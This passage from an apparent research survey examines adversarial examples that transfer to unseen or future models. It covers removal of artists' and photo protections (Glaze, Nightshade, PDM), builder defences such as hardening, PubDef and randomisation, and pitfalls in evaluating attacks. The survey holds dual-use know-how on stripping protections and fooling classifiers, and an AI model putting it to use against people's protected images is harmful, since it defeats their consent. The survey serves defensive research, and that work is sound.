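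Protections prepared on newer models do better against those models. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) used FLUX.2, a current editor with 32 billion parameters. Such editors use attention to find the parts of the original picture they need, and VETO alters the picture so that this attention spreads out over everything. With a budget of only 4/255, VETO reduced the success rate from 78.67% to 0.67% for edits within the original scene, and from 83.33% to 6.00% for edits that move a person or object into a new scene.

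VETO's alterations also worked on fine-tuned and distilled versions of the same editor (a distilled model is trained to imitate a larger or slower one). This is encouraging for someone who expects the next model to be a variant of today's, but it is weaker evidence about a new design, because Grebe and colleagues prepared the alterations separately for each of the two editors in their main tests.

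Protection also depends on the picture itself. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six methods to 300 artworks and found that the same method at the same strength protected some works well and others hardly at all. Works that were difficult to protect with one method tended to be difficult with the others. Their tool, PATINA, therefore runs one short trial on an artwork to predict which method and strength will be enough. The predictions can be adjusted for another generator, such as SDXL, but only after someone has personalised that generator on a few artworks, which an artist cannot do for a generator that does not exist yet.

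### Cleaning the picture first

Someone who wants to misuse a protected picture can also try to remove the alteration. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with simple methods such as upscaling, in which a model redraws a picture at a higher resolution. Their user study found that people could easily bypass all existing protections against style imitation.

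Two years later, Park and colleagues found that some protections withstand very little. Saving a photo as a JPEG raised PhotoGuard's score on SD 1.5 from 0.172 to 0.408, almost the same as for an unprotected photo. PDM trains against JPEG compression, and its score rose only from 0.070 to 0.123. But noisy upscaling, which adds noise before redrawing the picture, raised PDM's score to 0.411 and removed the protection completely.

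PATINA's tests were somewhat more favourable. With a budget of 18/255, the best single method still protected 47% to 55% of the artworks after noisy upscaling, depending on the measure. An artwork counted as protected if about half of the imitations had lost its style or were too distorted to use. Kang and colleagues used a larger budget than Park and colleagues and personalised the generator on one picture at a time, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

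An adversarial example that fails to transfer to a classifier fails only against that classifier, but a protected picture can lose its protection against every model if the alteration fails to transfer to one image generator. That generator can redraw the picture without the alteration, and the clean copy will then work on all other models, including the one the protection was made for. Zhao and colleagues built a cleaner of this kind from a FLUX model in about four hours, using only public, unprotected pictures. They compared edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater similarity. For a protection called AdvPaint, cleaning raised the similarity from 13.83 to 19.35, compared with 19.58 for unprotected pictures put through the same cleaner.

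Removing the protection from a photo may not require a specialized tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary image models a protected picture and a prompt such as "Denoise this image". This worked against six kinds of protection, including some watermarks, and did better than removal methods designed for particular protections. Larger and more advanced models removed more. The researchers tried to strengthen two of the protections by preparing them against the cleaning model itself, but the model still removed them. Someone who waits to train on protected photos will therefore probably have better tools for removing the protection, as well as better image generators.

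Image generators can also be adapted to protected pictures. Peng and colleagues add a small set of new parameters to the generator's encoder and decoder, without changing the pictures themselves. They train these parameters so the model reproduces the protected pictures accurately, which brings the distorted features back towards their normal values. This weakened all nine protections they tested and, unlike training the face recogniser, requires no unaltered pictures.

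### What the tool-makers say

The makers of these tools acknowledged part of the problem from the start. *Glaze* (2023), a paper on a popular tool for protecting artists' styles, lists being "future-proof" as an inherent challenge and notes that people can still imitate an artist using older, unprotected works.

The Glaze team has also answered particular attacks. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) dealt with one cleaning method, using code that its designers had shared before they published it. Zhao and colleagues later tested IMPRESS on six other protections and found that it often left the edits no better than before, so some reported attacks may be weaker than they seem. After researchers showed that noisy upscaling could remove Glaze's alterations, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which they said was more resistant. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results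 in also removing the new version's alterations.

*Nightshade* (2023), about a tool from the same team, gives a different kind of answer. The tool alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns to confuse one subject with another, which is meant to discourage companies from taking pictures without permission. To filter out such pictures, a company would have to check millions or billions of pictures. If it succeeded, it would leave the altered ones out of its training data, as the artist wanted. This argument does not help someone hiding from face recognition, because the trainer can discard their altered photos and use an unaltered one. It also assumes that the company will discard the pictures it detects rather than clean them.

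The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reported that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by June 2025 and that researchers had found significant weaknesses in both.

### Protection built into the model

Some researchers now want the companies that release image generators to help protect photos. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026), the company trains its model to turn any picture altered with an existing tool into a high-contrast pattern and to process other pictures normally. Alterations usually work less well on newer models, but with this method an old alteration could work better on a new model whose builder supported the tool.

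The paper requires the protection to stop the misuse, leave ordinary pictures unaffected, work with the tools people already use, and survive attempts to remove it. Surviving removal is difficult if the company publishes the model's parameters, since anyone can then retrain the model to treat protected pictures normally. The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one protection tool, Mist. They measured how much edits of protected pictures differed from edits of the originals, and a model without the built-in protection scored 0.225.

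| Training | Before the removal attempt | After 20 rounds of retraining | Fidelity on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| Also trained against short removal attempts | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| Also trained against long removal attempts | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The first two models lost their protection after one round of retraining. The third kept most of its protection through all 20 rounds, but it reproduced ordinary pictures noticeably less well, which affects everyone who uses the model. A second run of the third method retained 0.495 instead of 0.622. The researchers did not test removal attempts designed against this method, and they describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

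The company still has to choose its protection before it knows how people will try to remove it, because it cannot recall the parameters after publishing them. The experiment also assumes that nobody can get an unprotected copy of the parts the company modified. That could hold for a new generator, but many capable generators without such protection are already public, and people can keep using them.

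## What the builder of the future model can do

An attacker who prepares an input before a model's release leaves the builder time to respond. Even a builder who never sees the altered input can make it less likely to work by choosing a model unlike the ones the attacker probably used. Each of the main options removes something the attacker relied on, but each has a drawback.

| Builder's choice | What the attacker can no longer assume | Main cost |
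|---|---|---|
| Harden the model | Small changes that fool ordinary models will fool this one | More computation and more mistakes on ordinary inputs |
| Train against attacks from public models | A downloaded model is a good enough surrogate | Weak protection against queries or a leak |
| Depart from public designs and encoders | The target shares parameters or a training recipe with something public | More data and computation of the builder's own |
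| Keep the details secret | They know which kind of surrogate to use | Fewer outsiders looking for faults |
| Vary the deployed model | The altered input has to fool only one model | Several models to train and maintain |

### The guessing game over hardening

Attackers do better when the surrogate and the target are both hardened or both ordinary. Fenaux and colleagues therefore treated hardening as a game in which the builder chooses whether to harden the target and the attacker chooses whether to use a hardened surrogate.

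The table gives their ImageNet results for VNI-FGSM with a budget of 4/255. This attack uses momentum and gradients from nearby inputs. Each number is the percentage of altered photos that the target mislabels, so lower is better for the builder.

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

These numbers include mistakes that the models make anyway. Without an attack, the ordinary targets mislabel 24.22% of the photos and the hardened ones 28.34%.

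Suppose that neither side knows the other's choice. If the builder always hardens, the attacker will use a hardened surrogate and cause 36.41% errors. An ordinary target would do slightly better against that surrogate, at 34.84%, but a builder who always used one would invite an ordinary surrogate and 58.16% errors. Both sides should therefore choose at random. If the builder uses an ordinary model with probability q, the two surrogates are equally good for the attacker when

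58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.2153, so the builder should harden about 78% of the time. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use a hardened surrogate about 95% of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07%.

Now suppose the builder discloses the choice first. Announcing an ordinary model would lead to an error rate of 58.16%, so the builder announces a hardened one. The attacker matches it, and the error rate is 36.41%, which is 0.34 percentage points higher than without disclosure.

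Against the same attack on CIFAR-10, the builder has no reason to randomise, because a hardened target makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker uses (15.68% instead of 85.55% with one, and 29.47% instead of 29.82% with the other). A sensible attacker already expects a hardened target, so announcing it does not raise the error rate. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosing the builder's choice raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not change it on CIFAR-10.

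Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their numbers support this, but such small losses in security would hardly justify secrecy on their own. The losses also arise only because a builder who discloses has to give up randomising. The builder could publish the policy of hardening 78% of the time and keep only the outcome secret. The expected error rate would still be 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker used.

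Secrecy protects a model far more when the attacker guesses wrong. An attacker who expects an ordinary model but faces a hardened one achieves an error rate of 30.01% on ImageNet instead of 36.41%, and 15.68% on CIFAR-10 instead of 29.47%. Wrong guesses may have been common, because earlier evaluations of these attacks used only ordinary surrogates. On hardened CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best with a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.19. Builders who relied on the earlier evaluations would have thought their hardened models were safer than they were.

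The game also counts only altered inputs, while most of a model's inputs are usually unaltered. On ImageNet, the hardened models make 4.12 points more errors on ordinary photos and, if the attacker knows the builder's choice, 21.75 points fewer on altered ones. Let s be the share of inputs that someone has altered. Hardening reduces the total number of errors only if

21.75s > 4.12(1 − s)

which requires s to be above about 16%. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is about 10%. Few services face anything like that many attacks, so a builder has reason to harden only if the errors that attackers cause are much more harmful than the others. That is plausible for a malware detector but not for an app that sorts holiday photos. The attacker can make the same estimate, and may be able to guess from the product alone whether the builder has hardened the model.

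### Surrogates that work on both kinds of target

A December 2025 study by Awad and colleagues seems to contradict part of this. They hardened 36 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and found that adversarial examples prepared on hardened surrogates transferred better to every kind of target. They prepared attacks on eight small networks and tested them on sixteen larger ones, with half of each group hardened. The table converts their average accuracies into error rates, for comparison with the game above.

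| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 67.12 | 51.91 |
| Hardened surrogate | 73.42 | 86.84 |

In both studies, hardened surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against hardened targets. Against ordinary targets, hardened surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones in Fenaux and colleagues' study, but not in Awad and colleagues'. If Awad and colleagues' results applied generally, the attacker would use a hardened surrogate whether or not the builder hardened the model, so disclosing that choice would not help the attacker.

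An important difference is the budget: Awad and colleagues used 16/255, four times what Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports results for both budgets. At 16/255, a plain ten-step attack on a hardened Swin transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, while the same attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time. At 4/255, the attack on a hardened ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time. The budget may not account for the whole drop from 78.5% to 5.6%, because the hardened surrogates also differ.

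Awad and colleagues looked at which parts of a picture their networks relied on, and their results suggest why the budget matters. To recognise an ostrich, a hardened DenseNet used the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version used feather texture and patches of background. Disguising a head probably takes a larger change than disturbing a texture, but if it succeeds, it is likely to mislead many classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that success at 16/255 may also come from general damage to the picture rather than a weakness the models share.

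The surrogates also differ in how strongly they were hardened. Awad and colleagues trained theirs to resist changes of only 2/255, while Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks hardened models by their resistance to stronger attacks. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that light hardening makes a network a better surrogate but heavy hardening makes it worse. They explain that hardening helps transfer by making the network smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less as the input moves, but also hurts transfer by turning the gradient away from those of ordinary networks. The first effect outweighs the second only while the hardening is light.

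The results also depend on the attack. Awad and colleagues used only MIG, which combines momentum with gradients taken at several levels of brightness, while Fenaux and colleagues averaged results over nine very different attacks. When they used their most resistant CIFAR-10 surrogate to attack ordinary targets, LGV produced an error rate of 95.48% and SSAH produced 11.06%. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which may undo the hardening.

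Neither study separates these factors, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. But a builder who does not harden a model cannot assume that attacks prepared on hardened surrogates will fail, particularly where attackers can make large changes. The hardened targets in Awad and colleagues' study are a poor guide to what hardening can achieve, because they were tested on changes eight times as large as those used in their training and already mislabelled roughly a third of unaltered photos.

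### Weaknesses that hardened models share

When builders harden their models in similar ways, an attack that breaks one model may also work on the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, measured this using simple attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255, on only those pictures that every model had labelled correctly.

The risk was modest for adversarially trained classifiers. The ten-step attack fooled the four adversarially trained surrogates on 14.2% to 42.0% of the pictures, and other adversarially trained classifiers on 5.8% on average. Attacks transferred even less from ordinary models to adversarially trained ones. For example, an attack prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained version of the same network on 0.4% of the pictures.

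Purifiers, which try to remove any adversarial change from a picture before it reaches the classifier, did much worse. They may blur the picture, compress it, or add noise and have a diffusion model redraw it. The researchers prepared their attack through DDIM, a fast purifier of the redrawing kind, and averaged the gradients over several runs because the noise is random. The altered pictures then got past all eight other purifiers, with success rates from 58.0% to 96.2%. DiffPure let through 6.0% of the adversarial examples prepared without a purifier and 63.6% of those prepared through DDIM. For SSNI, the rate rose from 6.2% to 91.2%.

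These tests gave the attacker a large advantage, because every purifier fed into the same ResNet-50 classifier and the attacker had its parameters. The attack would presumably succeed less often against an upcoming model with an unknown classifier. The attacker also had to choose the right purifier to practise on. When the attacker practised on a simple averaging filter instead of DDIM, the success rate against DiffPure was only 7.4%.

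A builder who adds a purifier to a public classifier gets much less protection than the usual tests suggest. The paper recommends that builders aim for defences with different weaknesses, as well as making each one resistant to attack. For a single builder, this is a reason to avoid the most popular defence, or at least to test the new model against attacks prepared on published versions of that defence.

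### Training against the public models

If the attacker has nothing but public models to work with, the builder can download the same ones. *PubDef* turns this into a defence. Before training starts, the builder attacks the training pictures using a few public models. The new classifier f then learns from the original and altered pictures together:

minimise: average of ℓ(f(x), y) + π₁ ℓ(f(x₁), y) + … + πₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), y)

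Here x₁ to xₙ are versions of the picture x altered by different attacks, and the weights π₁ to πₙ set how much each attack counts. In practice, picking one attack at random at each step worked about as well as any alternative. The altered pictures do not depend on f, so the builder needs to make them only once, unlike in adversarial training. The paper estimates that 50 rounds of training take about half as long as they do with adversarial training.

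Three or four public models are enough if they come from different groups. For CIFAR-10, the paper used one ordinary model, two models hardened against different kinds of adversarial change, and one trained to cope with accidental damage such as blur. Leaving out that last model reduced accuracy under attack from 88.6% to 56.9%. Using all 24 public models in the study instead of four added only about one percentage point.

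The researchers tested the defence against 264 attacks, using 11 attack algorithms on each of the 24 public models. The table shows accuracy under the most effective attack. This favours the attacker, because someone who cannot query the target would not know which attack to choose.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
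| Best adversarially trained model of the same design | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lowers clean accuracy by less than two points on these datasets, which mostly removes the usual reason not to harden a model. It also coped well with attacks not used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% under the four attacks used in training and 88.6% under the most effective of the other attacks. On ImageNet, the gap was wider, with accuracies of 70.6% and 63.0%.

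The builder of an upcoming model has an advantage in timing. Someone who alters a photo today can use only today's public models, and a builder who starts next year can use all of them too. Trainers of face recognisers have the same advantage when they learn from the output of photo-protection tools, except that the builder of an upcoming model does not need to know which tool the attacker used.

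The protection depends on the paper's assumptions about the attacker. Someone with the model's parameters can reduce its accuracy to 0%. With 1,000 queries, an attacker reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 75.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy to 92.6%. According to the paper, a determined attacker could also train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence without any queries.

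PubDef learns from only one plain attack algorithm, so its builder should also keep testing it against better attacks as they appear. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) included PubDef in a later comparison of 23 attacks and 11 defences, and found that a defence may largely overfit to attacks similar to the ones used to develop it. Their main example is DiffPure, which had seemed better than adversarial training against attackers with full access, but was vulnerable to transfer attacks that changed the content of a picture in a different way.

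### Departing from public designs

A builder who avoids a public encoder prevents the attacker from having nearly full access, but then has to replace what the encoder had already learned. Builders who want to keep the encoder can use the defences for shared encoders.

Choosing an unusual architecture, or hiding the one in use, seems to help less than one might expect. According to *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, networks that had not finished training made better surrogates than a network with the target's own architecture and training procedure, which researchers had wrongly treated as the worst case for the defender.

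A more direct method is to train the new model to differ from the public ones. The PubDef paper tested this by holding the public models fixed and penalising the new model whenever its gradients pointed the same way as theirs. This penalty protected the model less than ordinary adversarial training did. Training the model on the actual attacks worked better than trying to make it different in general.

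Changing the training settings is much less demanding. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied four settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lowering the learning rate improved resistance to transfer attacks by up to 64%. They attribute this to the target model becoming less smooth, which makes its gradients less similar to those of a typical surrogate. All ten surrogates used default settings, so some of the benefit may come from the mismatch, and an attacker who expected a low learning rate might be able to reduce that benefit.

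The same change makes the model easier to attack with queries. Raising the learning rate improved resistance to these attacks by up to 28%. Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that balance the two threats, and got the best results from groups of models trained on separate parts of the data. A builder who plans to release the model publicly cannot tune it for transfer attacks alone, because attackers will be able to query it as soon as it is released.

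### Varying the deployed model

The builder can also train several models and choose among them at random, either once before release or separately for each input. An attacker who could fool any one of them then needs a change that fools them all to be sure of success. If every change fools only one of two models, as with classifiers A and C at the smaller budget, choosing between them by coin toss halves the attacker's chance of success.

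Switching among models works only if they have different weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that switching among similar defences may not stop an attack that transfers between them. For example, if the same altered picture gets past each of five purifiers, it will get through whichever one the system picks.

Choosing at random among specialized classifiers may also work less well than training one classifier broadly, at least when the builder knows what attacks to expect. The PubDef researchers trained four classifiers, each on attacks from a different public model, and calculated the best probabilities for choosing among them at random. Against an attacker who also chose as well as possible, the expected accuracy was 73.0%. A single classifier trained on all four attacks was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate against each of them.

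Choosing a model at random for each input has another drawback if the attacker can try again. Suppose an altered file fools two of a mail service's five models. It has a 40% chance of getting through on the first attempt, but if the sender submits it four times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If the service instead chose one model at the start and kept the choice secret, repeated attempts would leave the chance at 40%, although an attacker who got through would then know that the file works.

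Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing defences might bring larger gains if attacks transfer poorly between them. The builder could create such a mixture by, for example, using models with different secret keys, as in Gmail's defence.

### Secrecy and outside testing

A builder who keeps a defence secret may also fail to learn that it does not work. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) retested several published defences with stronger attacks. The accuracy of one of them, PixelDefend, on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% in its original evaluation to below 10% in the new one. The paper calls this difference, here more than 65 points, an "obscurity bound", because the defence appeared to give that much protection only until it was attacked properly. For adversarial training, the retest showed only that accuracy was somewhat below the original 47%.

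Attackers without any access to a model can exploit such faults too. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) fooled eight leading defences 82% of the time on average using transfer alone, by finding a change that still worked when the picture shifted slightly. Keeping the parameters secret would not have protected these models. Their builders could learn of the problem because other researchers knew about the defences and could test them. The discovery that hardened surrogates work better against hardened targets also depended on public collections of models.

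Secrecy also becomes less useful once the model is in service. PubDef's results show that a model that resists transfer can fail after 1,000 queries. The answers can also help an attacker train a better surrogate for later attacks. A leak of the parameters is worse. If the defence depends on the attacker lacking query access and the parameters, the builder needs to limit queries and protect the parameters for as long as the model is in use.

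A builder can publish the training method and the test results while hiding a key, a random seed or the outcome of a random choice. These are easier to keep secret than the method, and if one leaks, the builder can draw another and retrain. A secret method is harder to replace, and outsiders will not have checked it.

The timing of the builder's disclosures also matters. Knowing whether the model is hardened helps someone who is still choosing a surrogate, but not someone who has already posted an altered photo and cannot change it. A builder worried mainly about such fixed inputs could have outsiders test the model in confidence before release and publish the details afterwards. They would still help anyone preparing an attack on the next version, unless the builder changes enough between versions.

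## Testing an attack on a model that does not exist yet

Until a model exists, nobody can measure how often an attack fools it. Researchers must test the attack on other models and treat the result as an estimate. They can hold back one existing model while preparing the attack, hold back a whole type of architecture, wait for new models to come out, or run a contest in which other people build the targets. Each method can give a misleading estimate, usually by making the attack look better than it is.

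### Leaving out one model at a time

The easiest test is to prepare the attack on some of the available models and try it on another. Repeating this with each model in turn as the target makes the result depend less on a lucky choice of target. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on six models.

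The study is about object detection, not classification. In cooperative perception, cars send each other the features that their networks compute from sensor data, and each car combines these with its own to locate the objects around it. The attacker controls one of the cars and alters the features it sends. Each of the six models uses one of two backbones, PointPillars or SECOND, and one of three ways of merging the features. To attack each model, the attacker used the other five as surrogates.

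The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. Lower scores mean a better attack.

| Held-out model | No attack | Attack prepared on the other five | Attack with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars + V2VNet | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| PointPillars + AttFusion | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| PointPillars + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
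| SECOND + V2VNet | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| SECOND + AttFusion | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SECOND + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Results with full access are a poor predictor of results without it. SECOND with AttFusion lost 0.82 when the attacker had full access, more than any other model, but only 0.25 when the attacker did not.

When one model is held out as the target, its close relatives remain among the surrogates. Here, every target shared its backbone with two surrogates and its merging method with a third. Lin and colleagues measured how much this matters by limiting the attacker to three surrogates. With a defence called FLD in use, attacks built on three surrogates with mixed backbones lowered the score by 0.27 on average, but attacks built on three surrogates that all had the backbone the target lacked lowered it by only 0.18. The smaller number is the better guide if the future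 model is expected to have a new backbone.

### Leaving out a whole type of model

A stricter test holds back every model of one type. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 image classifiers of four types: convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks (whose units send brief pulses) and dynamic networks (which process more of the image when their confidence is low). The perturbation budget was 16/255.

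Adversarial pictures prepared on a ResNet-50 with the LinBP attack fooled DenseNet-121 92.88% of the time, Inception-v3 55.60% of the time and a large vision transformer 2.74% of the time. A researcher who held out only the DenseNet for testing would have reported a success rate above 90%. The choice of target also changed which attack looked best. LinBP was more successful than another attack, SGM, on convolutional and spiking networks but less successful on transformers.

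Yu and colleagues also counted how many of the 18 models, including the surrogate, each altered picture fooled. When they used random resizing on a vision transformer, the average picture fooled 9.4 models, or about half. Only 5.56% of the pictures fooled all 18, and that was the best result of any combination they tried.

But researchers can hold out only types of model that already exist. Anyone who holds out transformers today also knows from other people's papers which methods work on them.

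Testing an attack on models that came out after it was made avoids the problem of hindsight, at least if the researchers fixed the attack beforehand. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested an attack on models from 2015 to 2020, but all of those models were already available to them, so they were reconstructing what someone could have done in 2015. A model's release date can also mislead, because a new model may contain a much older encoder.

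### The 2017 competition

In a contest, attackers cannot choose targets that suit them, because other people build the targets. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes an early contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. Teams submitted programs that altered pictures, programs that classified them, or both. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence.

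They used 5,000 pictures that they had kept secret. For each batch of 100, they drew a budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and an attack had at most 500 seconds to process the batch. An attack's score was the share of successes over all N pictures and all the defences in the set D:

score(a) = (1 / (|D| × N)) × the number of pairs (d, k) for which defence d mislabels a(I_k)

Here a(I_k) is the altered version of picture k. In a targeted attack, only the chosen wrong label counted.

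The entrants could do some testing before the deadline. They had 1,000 practice pictures, and the organisers held three optional development rounds in August and September, in which they ran everyone's current programs against each other. An entrant could see whether a change had raised their score against the other entries, which is a little like sending a few queries and getting back only an average. But the defenders could also change their programs until the deadline on 1 October, so attackers and defenders in effect made their final choices at the same time.

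| Attack | Average success | Success against the defence that resisted it best |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL, 1st, untargeted | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Sangxia Huang, 2nd, untargeted | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| iwiwi, 4th, untargeted | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| One-step baseline, untargeted | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| TSAIL, 1st, targeted | 40.2% | 0% |

The first two attacks were almost equal on average, but Huang's, which came second, did two and a half times as well against its hardest opponent. The average also depends on which defences took part, since every weak one raises it. Someone preparing to attack a single carefully defended model would have had good reason to prefer Huang's.

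Huang had also run a held-out test that we can compare with the blind result. The attack was built on seven surrogates and tested on networks outside that set. At the largest budget, it fooled an ordinary network 91.69% of the time and two hardened ones 62.76% and 58.11% of the time. The competition average of 77.7% falls within that range, but the worst case of 34.1% is far below it. The competition's smaller budgets explain some of the gap, but the held-out test still predicted success against the typical defence better than against the hardest one.

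The targets in this contest were also more familiar to the attackers than a future model might be. The second-best defence put random resizing and padding in front of a public hardened network, and TSAIL had that same network among its eight surrogates. Even so, a small addition to a defence could make an attack much less successful. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth, tested three public hardened networks together against an attack prepared on a set that included all three. The attack succeeded on 99.38% of the pictures, but on only 48.75% after Berdibekov added a simple filter that smooths the picture in two-by-two windows.

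### Faults that flatter an attack

The six driving models were all trained on the same data, as are the models in most transfer studies. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that removing most of this overlap can significantly reduce an attack's success. But Richards and Forsythe found no simple relationship between the degree of overlap and success, so researchers need targets trained on other data and can't just subtract a fixed amount from the measured success rate.

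The labels may differ as well. Suppose the surrogates distinguish breeds of dog but the target only has the label "dog". An attack that changes the prediction from "beagle" to "foxhound" may succeed on every surrogate, but the target will still predict "dog".

A target also stops being unseen once researchers have used it to choose their settings. Suppose ten versions of an attack all have a true success rate of 60%, and someone tests each on a different set of 100 pictures. The best of the ten will score about 68% on average by luck alone, so a paper that reports only that version will overstate the attack's success rate by about eight points. Lin and colleagues used one of their six supposedly unseen models to compare several ways of combining the surrogates' results, so their figure for that model may be slightly too favourable.

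*ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks detectors of faked images, shows how to avoid this. The method stores all the altered versions of a picture and picks the one that does best on the surrogates. The researchers try only that version on the target and never choose another after seeing the result.

Comparisons between attacks can also be unfair because papers usually give every attack the same number of steps, even though a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 100 steps each and found SMI-FGSM slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. When they instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch, MIDI-FGSM did better because it was nearly twice as fast. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it for long enough.

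The 2017 competition limited time rather than steps, but that did not account for all the computation either. The iwiwi team's program took a median of 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for TSAIL's, because it used a generator the team had trained beforehand.

Running an attack for longer does not always help, because it can overfit to the surrogates. Suya and colleagues found that one attack on a hardened target was most successful after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end. The attacks also fooled the surrogates almost every time within a few steps, long before they worked well on the targets. An attacker therefore cannot use the loss or the success rate on the surrogates to decide when to stop. A researcher who reports the best step has used the target's outputs to find it, which a no-query attacker cannot do.

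Attacks are hard to tell apart when they are tested only on easy targets. Against ordinary networks with a generous budget, almost every attack that Suya and colleagues tested succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Against a hardened network, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues showed that tests using only ordinary surrogates make hardened targets look safer than they are. This is one of the few common testing faults that make an attack look worse.

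### One input and one attempt

An attacker who wants to get a thousand pictures past a filter can plan around an average success rate of 60%, but an attacker with one picture and one attempt cannot tell from the average whether that picture will work. Each picture might have a 60% chance of working against any new model, or 60% of the pictures might always work and the rest never. In the second case, the attacker would gain a great deal by finding out which pictures work.

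In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue that it is "practically impossible" to find out in advance whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. Their example is someone who has to walk past an airport's face recogniser and would not accept even a 20% chance of failure. They conclude that transfer is not much of a threat from attackers who cannot risk failing.

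In one experiment, the attacker knew everything about the target except its random seed. Katzir and Elovici used one network to make 100 different alterations to each of 100 CIFAR-10 photos, then tried them on 100 other networks with the same design and training data. An alteration fooled 36% of these networks on average, and hardly any fooled all of them. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the average was 8%.

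The researchers then made matching alterations on two surrogates that differed only in their seeds. The two versions of an alteration had the same result on a target 80% of the time, mostly because both failed. Agreement fell to 27% when the researchers left out alterations that never fooled any target.

The last experiment targeted random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. Alterations to handwritten digits that had fooled 8% of the neural networks fooled 74% of the forests. The correlation between an alteration's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24.

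"Practically impossible" seems too strong for targets that resemble the surrogate. The attack in these experiments stops very close to the surrogate's border between two classes, and alterations that only just fool a surrogate are the least likely to transfer. The test with two surrogates also compares two different alterations, so it does not show what happens if an attacker makes one alteration and tries it on several more networks of their own.

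Judging by the paper's numbers, this would work quite well. If every alteration to a CIFAR-10 photo had the same 36% chance of fooling each network, the alterations' success rates over the 100 networks would hardly vary. If 36% of the alterations always worked and the rest never did, the standard deviation of those rates would be √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48. Katzir and Elovici report 0.45. Taken at face value, this means that most alterations fooled either nearly all of the networks or nearly none, so trying an alteration on a handful of test networks would usually show which kind it was.

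The random forest result is a more serious obstacle for someone attacking an upcoming model. With a correlation of 0.24, success on one kind of target accounts for only about 6% of the variation in success on the other. An attacker can find out which alterations work on today's designs, but this may be very little help in predicting what will work on a new one.

### Choosing the best candidate in advance

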